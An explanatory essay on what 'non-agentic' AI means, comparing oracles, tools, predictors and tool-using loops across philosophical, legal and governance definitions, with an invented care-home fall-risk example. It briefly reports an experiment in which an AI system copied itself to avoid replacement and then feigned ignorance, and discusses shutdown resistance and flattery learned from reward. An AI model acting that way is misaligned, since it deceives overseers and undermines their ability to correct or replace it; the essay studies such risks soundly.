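# Defining non-agentic AI systems and telling them apart from autonomous agents

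## What non-agentic AI means and who needs it defined

A non-agentic AI system answers, predicts or classifies without pursuing goals of its own in the world. An agentic system chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, usually over several steps and with feedback from its surroundings. Software that estimates the chance of rain tomorrow is clearly non-agentic, while software that takes the instruction "book me a week in Lisbon", compares flights, fills in the forms and pays is clearly agentic.

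Many systems fall somewhere in between, and for those the word "non-agentic" is ambiguous unless the writer states which kind of agency the system lacks. Some writers mean that the system has no goals. Others mean that it can affect things only by returning an answer, and others that a person approves whatever it does. Approval is a matter of autonomy, the degree to which a system works without a person deciding or checking each step, and a system can be autonomous without having goals. A welding robot may repeat one movement all night with nobody in the building, and few people would say it has a goal.

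### One language model in four forms

A single language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can pass through most of this range. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns the probability that each word in its vocabulary (strictly, each fragment of a word) comes next. Billions of adjustable numbers inside the function determine those probabilities. Training adjusts these numbers automatically and repeatedly until the outputs do better on some measure.

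A plain text predictor is scored on how much probability it gave to the word that actually came next in text from books and web pages. Given "The resident got up in the night and", it will put a high probability on "fell" or "went" and a tiny one on "photosynthesis". An ordinary program then only picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, sees a problem even at this stage, because people with goals wrote the text. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that imitates how people write may also imitate the goals behind their writing, including unstated ones.

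The developer turns the text predictor into a chat assistant by training it further. The model writes many answers, people mark the ones they approve of, and the developer converts those marks into a numerical reward that further training increases. This is reinforcement learning, which TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes as a virtual carrot for helpful answers and a virtual stick for the rest. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, an April talk, Bengio (2025) compares the whole process to training an actor, either to imitate people or to please them. The text predictor was trained to match the next word in existing text, whereas the assistant is trained to give answers people like, so flattery can also earn a high reward. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit that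 Bengio launched in 2025, uses the term "implicit agency" for a possible result of this training, which is goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that the system's stated answers may not reveal. The chat assistant still only returns text, and tests are needed to determine how much implicit agency a given assistant has.

A tool is a program outside the model that does something, such as searching the web, changing a calendar or sending an email. The model cannot run a tool itself, but it can write a request in an agreed format, such as a line with the calendar's name, a date and a time. The scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the model, detects these requests. In a cautious setup, the scaffold stops at each request and shows it to a person. If the person agrees, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

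Then the developer removes the stop. The scaffold now runs each request immediately, pastes in the result and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model writes that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a step limit. The "AI agents" that companies sell are usually loops of this kind.

Turning a text predictor into a chat assistant may change every weight in the model but hardly expands what it can affect. Moving from approved tool calls to an autonomous loop may only require deleting a few lines of scaffold code, with no change to the weights. A person who thinks of agency as learned goals will therefore start worrying at the chat assistant or earlier, while a person who thinks of it as carrying out actions will start at the loop. Bengio and colleagues accept that their proposed safe question-answerer could also become part of an agent without changes to the model. Someone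 can ask it what to do to reach a goal, do that, report what happened and ask again, and the person and the system together then form an agent.

### Oracles, tools and predictors

The contrast is older than these models. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed it in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) under the name "Oracle AI", a system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were thinking of an AI far more intelligent than people, which might steer the future according to flawed goals, and restricting it to answers was meant to remove most of its means of doing so. They still found considerable difficulties, some of which arise because limiting a system to answers doesn't change the goals behind them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several examples. An oracle's responses might manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions,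 or make the world simpler and so easier to answer questions about.

Holden Karnofsky thought that the whole discussion had skipped a more ordinary possibility. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, and people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His critique of the institute, posted in May 2012, became the most upvoted article ever on the web forum Less Wrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* entry. The example at its centre is Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the user follows it, changes the settings or ignores it. Karnofsky called this a tool, and he described tools and agents as two short programs with the same first step. Let A be a possible action, D the data and P the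 quantity to maximise. Both programs compute

A\* = the action A with the highest P, given D.

The tool then displays A\*, with its likely effects and some high-scoring alternatives. The agent executes A\*.

Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate a calculation from what follows it, they can have the program display the result instead of acting on it. Such a program has no overall quantity to maximise, so it is a category error to say it "wants" something, and there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone. He distinguished it from the oracle on this ground, since the oracles he had read about were either agents confined to a box or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful. Some critics had told him that a tool would still need to gather data, which is already a kind of acting. He replied that the data set D stays fixed, and that if more data would help, the program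 can display a suggestion to collect it. He also expected tools to be the normal case, because practically all existing software ran as a tool or could do so. Even Watson, the IBM system that had played on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with their scores.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). His most interesting objection concerns the word "display". Suppose a chess computer advises moving a pawn and the user asks why. The complete reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no person can read. A useful tool therefore has to select what to show, which requires some way of ranking possible explanations by their effect on the user. In Karnofsky's terms, the step that was supposed to contain no search for a maximum now contains a second one, and this search takes the user's mind into account.

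Yudkowsky borrowed an illustration from a commenter. A sick man asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program predicts that he will take his own life if told he will certainly die soon, so it tells him that. He kills himself, which makes the forecast accurate and ends the disease at no cost, all without the program executing anything. A designer could change the ranking to score how good the outcome is instead of how accurate the user's beliefs are, but then a false statement may score well if it leads the user to a good result. In Yudkowsky's view, "just make suggestions" is an English sentence that does not solve the design problem. He also disputed that tools are the normal case, noting that computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking, and that trading programs buy and sell within microseconds.

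Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were largely talking about different parts of the system. Karnofsky's criterion is who carries out the action, which an engineer can check in ordinary software by reading the code. Yudkowsky's concern is how the system chooses what to display, and leaving out the "execute" line doesn't address that. Later technology has strengthened his point, because no programmer writes the scoring step in a neural network. It develops during training and is entangled with the rest of the network. Karnofsky partly changed his view in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, where he explained that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning made the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater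 risk that it would prove infeasible.

In a 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They treat agency as a matter of degree with three ingredients. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the ways a system can affect the world. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness is a tendency to steer towards some outcomes over others. They argue that dangerous agency needs all three, so a system with no goals and few affordances could be arbitrarily intelligent without having it. Their candidate is the Scientist AI, a predictor that would return probabilities for explanations and answers. Bengio called it an oracle with no hidden agent inside, and contrasted it with a decade of thinking about oracles that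 might contain one. The Scientist AI was a research plan in 2025, and in July 2026 LawZero announced a mathematical argument for its safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

An oracle can act only through its answers, a tool has no step that executes its plan, and the Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals. People call all three non-agentic, but a system could easily fit one of these descriptions and not another.

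### What people want the definition for

Much of the disagreement over the definition goes away once one asks what it is for. Bengio and his co-authors want to prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system. They argue that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources, so even an innocent-looking goal can give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. A safety researcher needs a definition that picks out the systems to which this argument does not apply. This need has become more pressing since experiments began to show such behaviour. In one that Bengio describes, an AI system read in its input files that a new version would replace it, ran a command to copy itself into the new version's place and, when a person asked what had happened, pretended not to know. As TIME pointed out in 2025, nearly all such cases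 came from carefully contrived experiments, though reports from real use had begun to appear. For safety purposes, wrongly classifying a system as non-agentic is much worse than wrongly classifying it as agentic. The evidence needed to classify a system is also hard to get, since part of it lies in how the developer trained the model.

Regulators and hospital purchasing departments have to decide which rules apply to many different products, usually before anyone has used them. They need a definition based on features that a manufacturer can document and an inspector can check, such as what the software can change and whether a person confirms the change first. A definition that depends on whether training left goals inside a neural network would be of little use to them, since even the manufacturer may not know.

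Courts, insurers and injured people need the definition after harm has occurred, when they want to know who is responsible. They examine a specific decision to find out who made it, who could have stopped it, and whether that person had the time and information to do so. The label can lead people to blame the wrong party. When everyone calls a system a tool, they tend to blame whoever was using it, even if that person had thirty seconds and a screen full of numbers. Calling it an agent may shift blame to the software, which cannot pay compensation or lose a licence.

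Yudkowsky's example of stability control shows that these purposes can lead to different classifications of the same system. Stability control detects when a car is skidding and brakes individual wheels before the driver acts. Someone worried about loss of control can call it non-agentic because it follows a fixed rule, makes no plans, and would not prevent a mechanic from disconnecting it. A rule-maker who wants extra testing for every function that acts before the driver can intervene has to call it agentic, because it selects an action and carries it out using feedback from the wheels. After a crash, neither label would help investigators determine whether the manufacturer, the garage or the driver was responsible.

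The chat assistant is the opposite case. A rule about software that acts without confirmation would not cover it, because it returns only text, but a researcher who takes implicit agency seriously would want to examine it closely. Neither is wrong, but it is a mistake to apply a label meant for one purpose to another, as when a vendor demonstrates that a product cannot execute anything and the buyer concludes that it has no tendency to steer the people who read its answers.

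### A fall-risk system in five versions

In care, these questions come up together, often about the same piece of software. In an invented example, a care home wants fewer falls and installs a system that reads each resident's age, medication and earlier falls, along with signals from a pressure mat under the mattress. A model uses this data to calculate the probability that the resident will fall in the coming night. The supplier offers five versions of the system.

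- **Version A** gives a score on request. A nurse selects a resident and sees a number, say 31 per cent.
- **Version B** recommends one measure, such as lowering the bed.
- **Version C** drafts a change to the resident's care plan. The change takes effect unless a nurse rejects it within an hour.
- **Version D** reschedules the night checks itself, and the new rounds appear on the staff's phones.
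- **Version E** talks to the resident through a speaker beside her bed. When the mat registers that she is sitting up, it urges her to stay in bed.

The model that calculates the probability could be the same in all five versions. They differ in the software around it and the position of the people. Version B shows the nurse one measure and none of the alternatives that scored almost as well. With version C, a nurse who is busy with an emergency on another floor during that hour lets the change through without having read it. Version D distributes a limited number of staff, so an extra visit to one room may mean a later visit to another. Version E cannot change the care plan or the rota, but it speaks to a woman who may be confused, or may need the toilet, at three in the morning with nobody else in the room.

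## Choosing the concept of agency to be denied

The supplier of the fall-risk software could call version A non-agentic and version D agentic, and most buyers would agree, but they would probably disagree about why. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and lawyers define agency for different purposes, and their definitions conflict even over simple machines. Anyone who writes "non-agentic" into a contract is denying that the system has agency in one of these senses, and should know which one.

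Four systems are enough to show the differences. A thermostat turns the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. A text-only language model is a chat assistant without tools that receives messages and returns text. A tool-using loop is the same model in a scaffold that runs each tool request immediately and feeds the result back to the model. A pure predictor receives a statement, such as "this resident will fall tonight", and returns a probability. Its developer trained it only to match what happened, and it keeps no memory of earlier statements.

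### Sensing, acting and adapting

The 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors, the parts it uses to change things. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, noted that this leaves much to the reader's interpretation. If the environment is whatever supplies the input and takes the output, then receiving input is sensing, producing output is acting, and every program is an agent, including all four systems. A stricter reader could exclude the predictor and the text-only model by not counting a returned answer as an action, but the definition does not require this. Russell and Norvig offered the notion as a tool for analysing systems and denied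 that it divides the world into agents and non-agents.

Franklin and Graesser did want to separate agents from other programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and whose actions affect what it senses later. The agenda requirement is weak, because goals built in by a designer satisfy it. They also expect an agent to work without anyone supplying its input or interpreting and using its output.

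Franklin and Graesser's standard non-agent is a payroll program. In a sense it perceives and acts, since it reads in hours and prints wages, but the wages normally don't affect what it reads next. It also runs once and then stays inactive until someone calls it again. A pure predictor is not an agent for the same two reasons. Franklin and Graesser concede that a thermostat is an agent, because the heat it switches on changes the temperature it measures. The task alone doesn't determine whether a program is an agent. A spell checker that someone runs over a finished letter is typically not one, while a spell checker that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might well be. A system is also an agent only with respect to some environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark.

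The text-only language model is hard to classify here. Its output affects its later input, because every word it produces is fed back in and its answer influences what the user types next. But a person has to type the message and make use of the answer, and nothing runs between messages. This makes the model seem more like payroll than a thermostat, though less so as the conversation gets longer. The tool-using loop passes easily, since the result of each request becomes part of its next input.

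Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, deliberately separates agency from mind and has described AI as agency without intelligence. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, summarise the three conditions for agency that he and J. W. Sanders set in 2004. The entity and its environment affect each other (interactivity), it functions without direct external control (autonomy), and it learns from past interactions and refines its behaviour (adaptability). The conditions don't include having goals. Even so, they are stricter about the thermostat than Franklin and Graesser's definition, because an ordinary thermostat doesn't learn. The predictor doesn't learn from the questions people ask it either. Whether language models qualify depends on what counts as learning. Wissuchek and Zschech include refinement through user feedback and continued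 training, and conclude that large models meet the condition. On a stricter reading they don't, because a conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged and the developer does the retraining.

### Choosing for reasons

Decision theory describes an agent with two functions. P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome o if the agent takes action a. U(o), the utility, is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility:

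EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that economic and game-theoretic models treat AI agents as maximising expected utility. This is flawed as a test of agency because an observer can invent the utility function U afterwards. If U assigns 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else, even a falling brick maximises expected utility. The formula distinguishes agents from bricks only if the values belong to the system and stay stable across situations.

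On that stricter reading, the thermostat is not an agent because it compares no outcomes. The pure predictor is not one either, because it can supply P but has no U, so someone else has to decide whether a fall is worse than a night of broken sleep. A loop that compares flights and buys the cheapest nearly qualifies, but it may rank the same flights differently when the request is reworded. Ward reports that language models do react to spurious features of a prompt. The text-only model has the same weakness and carries out no actions, although training on human approval may have given it something like preferences.

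Philosophers usually start from intentional action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, Markus Schlosser distinguishes a standard conception of agency from a standard theory. On the standard conception, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. Unintended acts also count as actions if they derive from intended ones. If you turn on a light and alert a burglar without meaning to, alerting him is also your action, because you meant to turn on the light.

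The standard theory, built on Davidson's work, adds that an intentional action is an event caused in the right way by the right mental states. These states make sense of the action from the agent's point of view. In the classic version, they are a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. Many philosophers now add intentions, which they think desires and beliefs cannot replace.

An example from Davidson shows why the phrase "in the right way" is needed. A climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to get rid of the weight by loosening his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His intention caused the movement he intended, but he did not act. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it as the most serious and persistent problem for the theory.

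On most versions of this view, a thermostat has no beliefs or desires. A pure predictor may have something like beliefs, but a belief without a desire doesn't lead to action. Whether a language model has either depends on what beliefs are. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who think that a system has a belief only if it has an internal state with the right content. Davidson also held that only beings with competence in language could have such states. In 1982 that requirement excluded dogs and every machine, but it no longer clearly excludes chat assistants.

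On Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires to a system, without examining its internal workings, when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The tool-using loop qualifies. Anyone who knows that its goal is a week in Lisbon and that it has just read that the first airline is full can predict that it will try a second, whereas nobody could work that out from its billions of weights. Saying that a thermostat wants 20 degrees and believes the room is at 18 also gives a correct prediction, but the prediction is no better than one based on how the switch works. Saying that a predictor "wants to be accurate" likewise adds nothing. Whether the thermostat and the predictor count as agents therefore depends on whether the description only has to predict correctly or has to predict better than a simpler one.

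Ward adopts Dennett's intentional stance and gives two definitions of agency that he considers essentially equivalent. Under the first, a system is an agent to the extent that describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful. Under the second, it is an agent to the extent that it reliably adapts its behavior across many environments to achieve coherent goals. These don't seem equivalent, because a chess program meets the first definition but not the second. The easiest way to predict its moves is to assume that it wants to win, but it can do nothing outside chess. The second definition is also the one a developer could design an experiment around. Some researchers have turned Dennett's idea into formal measures.

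### Norms of one's own, and other people's orders

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object that most definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, take "action" and "goal" for granted. They try to build agency from simpler parts and set three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

The first condition is individuality, which means that the system has to distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. A living cell does this by making its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.

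The next condition is interactional asymmetry, and they state it mathematically. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions under which the two affect each other. Then

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), both under the conditions Q.

Neither side has a special role in the first two equations. A third equation, Δp = H(S), introduces the asymmetry, where p is some part of Q that the system changes over a limited period. The paper's example is someone diving off a cliff. Once she is in the air, gravity causes nearly all of her motion, as it would if she had slipped. The dive is an action because her muscles changed the conditions from standing on rock to free fall.

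The last and most demanding condition, normativity, is that the change must serve a norm that the system generates itself and can fail to meet. A person with Parkinson's disease is a clearly distinct individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors serve no norm of hers, so they are not actions. A kitten has a norm, since its body must stay at a certain temperature, but when its mother warms it, she does the regulating. A bacterium that swims towards food to keep its metabolism going meets all three conditions.

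Barandiaran and colleagues do not say whether thermostats or language models are agents, but they conclude that systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, for example by optimising an externally fixed function, should not serve as models of agency. This settles most such cases. A person set the thermostat's dial, a developer chose what the predictor and the language model learned to do, and a user gives the loop its task. None of the four keeps itself in existence through its own activity.

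Two later summaries have changed this definition in opposite directions. The Stanford entry requires metabolism, which rules out even minimal agency in artificial systems. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly leave that possibility open, since they treat life as sufficient but not necessary and allow that self-sustaining habits or patterns of neural activity might do instead. Wissuchek and Zschech describe normativity as behaviour guided by specific goals or objectives, so the norm no longer has to come from the system. They combine this with Floridi and Sanders's conditions, leave out individuality, and find that large models meet every condition on the resulting list. The small change in wording changes the answer for these models from a clear no to a yes, so a specification that uses the definition should take it from the original paper.

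In law, agency is a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent's acts within that authority can bind the principal. Software cannot consent, so none of the four systems is an agent in this sense. Franklin and Graesser describe a looser everyday sense, acting in place of another with permission, and point out that it presupposes the ability to act. IBM used this sense in the 1990s when it defined intelligent agents as software that carries out operations on behalf of a user with some independence, and a company that advertises an agent to book your travel still uses it. The tool-using loop fits this everyday sense well.

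### The verdicts, and two machines to test them on

In the table, "disputed" means that a published source or a reasonable reading of the conditions would reverse the verdict. The row for the rational agent uses the stricter reading, which requires the values to be the system's own.

| Concept of agency | Thermostat | Text-only language model | Tool-using loop | Pure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
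| Perceiving and acting system | Yes | Yes, disputed | Yes | Yes, disputed |
| Autonomous agent | Yes | No, disputed | Yes | No |
| Agency without intelligence | No | Yes, disputed | Yes, disputed | No |
| Rational agent | No | No, disputed | Yes, disputed | No |
| Intentional action | No | No, disputed | No, disputed | No |
| Intentional stance | No, disputed | Yes, disputed | Yes | No, disputed |
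| Minimal agency | No | No, disputed | No, disputed | No |
| Legal agency | No | No | No, disputed | No |

A quick way to test a proposed definition is to apply it to the thermostat and to a tool-using loop that breaks into computer networks. The loop might scan a hospital's network for a weak password, write a plan, get in, and take another route when it finds one closed.

A concept of agency that includes thermostats is too broad to be worth denying. A fridge and a self-adjusting air mattress would also count as agents, because each senses something and acts to change what it senses next. A care home that required non-agentic equipment in this sense could use neither. Franklin and Graesser thought their class of agents was no doubt too large to be useful as it stood, and suggested adding requirements, such as planning or learning, for particular purposes.

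A concept of agency that classes the intruding loop as non-agentic is too demanding for safety work. Under minimal agency, a bacterium swimming towards sugar is an agent but the loop is not, because its goal came from someone else. A realist about beliefs and desires can reach the same conclusion about the loop by doubting that anything inside it is a desire. This conclusion doesn't help the people who run the network, since the loop works around their defences with or without desires. It may be the right conclusion in a later inquiry, though. There is little point in blaming a thing that can't understand blame or answer for what it did, and calling the loop "non-agentic" would direct the investigators to whoever started it.

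Another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, on action, gives a useful scale that runs from involuntary behaviour, through goal-directed activity such as a spider's, to intentional action and finally the autonomous acts of self-aware people. A definition for safety purposes should draw the line at about the spider's level. Ward's second statement does this by separating the thermostat, which does one thing in one setting, from the intruder, which keeps the same goal while changing its methods across many settings. Franklin and Graesser's definition would also work with planning added.

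### Do language models choose?

Most of the disputed entries in the table concern the text-only model and the loop. Two works from 2026 take opposite sides in that dispute. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models choose anything and concludes that they are not proper subjects of moral responsibility. He argues that responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments, and that such an agent needs both intrinsic intentionality, meaning mental states that are about something for the agent itself, and the capacity to take its actions as its own. He says language models have neither.

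Keshet explains intrinsic intentionality with a dog and a thermometer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that shows 22 °C in a cold room is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who look at it. Keshet puts a language model's words in the same class as the thermometer's reading.

The title refers to the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities. The choice is often partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet argues that this randomness adds variety but not authorship, because the system does not endorse the word that comes up. He applies this to newer models that write out intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers. They select by likelihood, by agreement among the candidates or by an outside score, and in his view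 none of these amounts to recognising a reason as a reason.

Keshet is right about the random draw, but if a language model chooses, it does so in the calculation that makes one word far more probable than another. One of the procedures he lists always takes the most probable word and involves no chance. His argument about sampling doesn't address the calculation, and for that he relies on older arguments. John Searle held that manipulating symbols by rule is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that can only relate them to other symbols.

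Keshet's account of training is also incomplete because it leaves out reinforcement learning. He writes that training does not use sampling and that models learn to predict the next word of existing text. That is true of the first stage, but in the reinforcement learning that follows, models are rewarded for answers they wrote themselves. Ward mentions that this stage arguably makes models more coherently goal-directed. If models become sensitive to results at all, this stage is an obvious place for it to happen.

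Keshet's reply to functionalism is also weaker than it could be. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role inside the system, between input and output. Keshet answers that matching inputs to outputs as a person does would not show that the states mean anything to the system, but this doesn't address their causal role.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured which of two competing answers prevails inside a model. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions that each model could answer correctly, but added a false answer to the question. For example, they stated that George Auriol worked in London before asking where he worked (the correct answer is Paris). While the model reasoned its way to an answer, they copied its internal states one at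 a time into a second run of the same model, at the position of the "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". A state scored 1 for Paris if the second run then wrote about Paris, and 0 otherwise. The "belief dominance" of Paris is the average score over all the words and layers they examined. Subtracting the dominance of London gives a number between −1 and +1, which is positive when Paris prevails.

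When the question contained no false answer, the median difference was 0.45 for Gemma and 0.61 for Llama, both in favour of the truth. A flat assertion of the false answer lowered it to −0.35 and 0.21. Mentioning the false answer in a neutral sentence, such as "London is a city", had a much smaller effect (0.34 and 0.49), so the models were not just reacting to the presence of a word. The claim's supposed source also mattered. In Gemma, the figure was −0.22 for an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 for an encyclopedia.

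The researchers then took an internal state that encoded the answer the model had rejected and added it to the model's computation while it reasoned. This shifted the relative score of the two answers as intended in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the direction, against 50 per cent by chance. The measure did not require the model to change its answer.

They also tested whether the models could report these states. Each model saw 30 labelled examples, then rated its own belief dominance as low, middle or high. On the factual questions, Gemma was right 42 to 48 per cent of the time and Llama 46 to 54 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. On a second task, which asked what a pronoun referred to, Llama did no better than chance. This modest evidence bears on Keshet's claim that a model's computation involves no self-reference.

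None of this evidence shows that a language model is an agent. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues assume from the outset that the models are agents and define an action as the final answer, which is what is in dispute. They measure beliefs but not goals. A pure predictor could pass the same tests, since it too would have internal states that respond to evidence and determine its answer. The climber's problem also applies here. Adding a state that encodes London makes the word "London" more likely, but mere association could have the same effect, so the result does not establish that the state works as a premise in the model's reasoning.

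Defenders of belief-guided agency would still have to find goals in the model. A goal here is an internal state that represents some result and combines with the model's beliefs, so that the same goal leads to a different step when a belief changes. Suppose researchers altered only the loop's information about which airline is full. If the loop then switched airlines but kept the same destination, that would be evidence of such a goal. The evidence would be stronger if the same internal state appeared in quite different tasks.

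Keshet would have to say what a model would do differently if it did have commitments. He infers their absence from a description of the mechanism, but a description of a brain as cells passing signals would not mention commitments either. He does provide the start of a test. A model may assert in one conversation that one ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, and he says that it has no capacity to reconcile the two. Someone could show the model both answers, ask it to settle the matter, and see whether it follows its decision later, including when doing so has a disadvantage. Failure would support Keshet, but success would not convince someone who thinks that meaning must be intrinsic, and it is then fair to ask whether any observation would.

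In 2025, Ward reviewed the evidence on agency and other conditions for personhood and found it inconclusive. The 2026 experiments add some evidence about beliefs but very little about goals.

### Matching the concept to the purpose

People who worry about losing control of AI systems do not need to settle this dispute first. The concept they need is robust adaptation towards coherent goals in an "as if" sense, meaning that the system behaves as though it had the goal, whatever is happening inside it. A tool-using loop can qualify on its behaviour alone. Whether a text-only model qualifies has to be tested.

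Franklin and Graesser's definition is more useful to an inspector or a purchasing department, because its conditions are largely visible in a product's design. They can check whether the output changes what the system later receives, whether the system keeps running without anyone calling it, and whether it needs a person to use the output. In the care home, version A gives a score on request and, like the payroll program, does not meet the conditions. Version D meets them, since the rounds it reschedules affect what the pressure mats register later that night. Version E only talks, but it also meets them, because the resident hears the voice and lies down again, which the mat registers. The thermostat meets them too, so a purchaser needs a further requirement, such as planning or a threshold for how much the system can affect.

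The thick concepts of agency suit questions of blame. If a system performs no intentional actions, or cannot hold a commitment, that is a reason to look for a responsible person, but it is not evidence that the system is safe. Legal agency is narrower still, and courts use it to decide whether one party's acts bind another. Minimal agency belongs in research on life and artificial organisms. In a product description it could easily mislead, because a supplier could truthfully call almost any current software non-agentic by that standard. Russell and Norvig's concept and the expected-utility formula are useful for analysing a system once someone has decided to treat it as an agent.

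A tender that covers both control and blame needs a separate statement for each, because a loop that orders medicines on its own can be agentic for the purpose of control but not for the purpose of blame.

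## Setting the unit and the threshold

Two people can agree on a concept of agency and still classify the same product differently. One may be looking at the language model, which only returns text, while the other is looking at the software that acts on that text. Or they may agree that a product plans ahead and never acts without a nurse's approval, but disagree about whether planning alone makes it an agent. A specification therefore also has to state what "non-agentic" applies to and how much agency that thing may have.

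### Model, product or workplace

Suppose the care home uses a language model to arrange its night checks. Every ten minutes the model receives the rota and the latest fall scores, and returns a line of text such as "MOVE room 12 FROM 02:00 TO 01:00". One product displays the line on a screen in the staff room and does nothing else. In a second product, the scaffold searches the text for lines that begin with MOVE, changes the rota to match, and includes the changed rota in the model's next input. The model and its output are the same in both products. If the unit is the model, it is therefore non-agentic in both cases, but if the unit is the product, only the first is non-agentic, because the second moves a visit without anyone deciding to move it.

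Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of official definitions, make the same point about database software. They argue that the most advanced language model has no agency at all when it is used only to generate text, while a smaller, older model is highly agentic once it runs in a loop with permission to change a database. But training may leave implicit agency in a chat assistant, so a researcher worried about loss of control still has to examine the model. For a purchasing department, though, the product is the right unit. Osmond and Jego describe a firm that takes a freely available model, wraps it in a loop with standard software and connects it to a live database. The model's developer did not build that agent and may not know it exists.

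People who catalogue AI agents also count products. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, listed 67 systems available in 2024 and left out bare language models. They also left out AutoGPT, well-known software for building loops of this kind, because they treated it as a development kit without a finished agent that met their criteria. For the next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 agents and found that nearly all ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Ordinary chat assistants run on the same families, so a label on the model would not tell a buyer whether a product was an agent or a chat assistant.

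A product may also have several configurations. Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, which is a sensible rule for a definition too. Otherwise a supplier could demonstrate the software with the loop switched off, then deliver it to customers who can turn the loop on in the settings. Updates can also make a product more agentic than the version that was assessed. Of the 30 products in the index, 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. A verdict therefore applies to one version with one set of permissions, and somebody has to repeat the check when either changes.

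The largest possible unit is the whole workplace. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, calls agentic AI a "socio-technical paradigm" whose value lies partly in how the systems interact with people and institutions. There is good reason to look this far, because people can carry out a system's output themselves. If the manager of a home with the screen-only product tells the night staff to enter every MOVE line as it appears, the residents get the same visits at the same times.

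A unit that includes the staff always contains agents, because people have goals and act on them, so no workplace could count as non-agentic. It works better to classify the product and write down what the classification assumes about the staff, for instance that they have the time and permission to reject a suggestion.

"The user approves each step" may mean that one program approves another's work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". In its example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot becomes a user itself when it passes the question to a specialised medical agent. If one program drafts the rota, a second approves it and a third enters it, each could look harmless in its own documentation, so a buyer has to classify all three together.

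### Lists of properties

Writers on governance tend to describe agency with a list of properties instead of a single definition. Casper and colleagues say that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition and decline to offer one. They use four properties that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2023:

- underspecification, meaning that the system can accomplish a goal without precise instructions on how to do so
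- directness of impact, meaning that its actions can affect the world with little or no human mediation
- goal-directedness, meaning that it acts as if it were pursuing a particular objective
- long-term planning, meaning that it reasons about how to approach a problem, makes a plan and carries it out step by step.

The choice of unit partly determines whether a system counts as an agent. A bare model only returns text, so on an ordinary reading it lacks directness of impact, however its developer trained it. If an agent needs all four properties, a bare model cannot be one.

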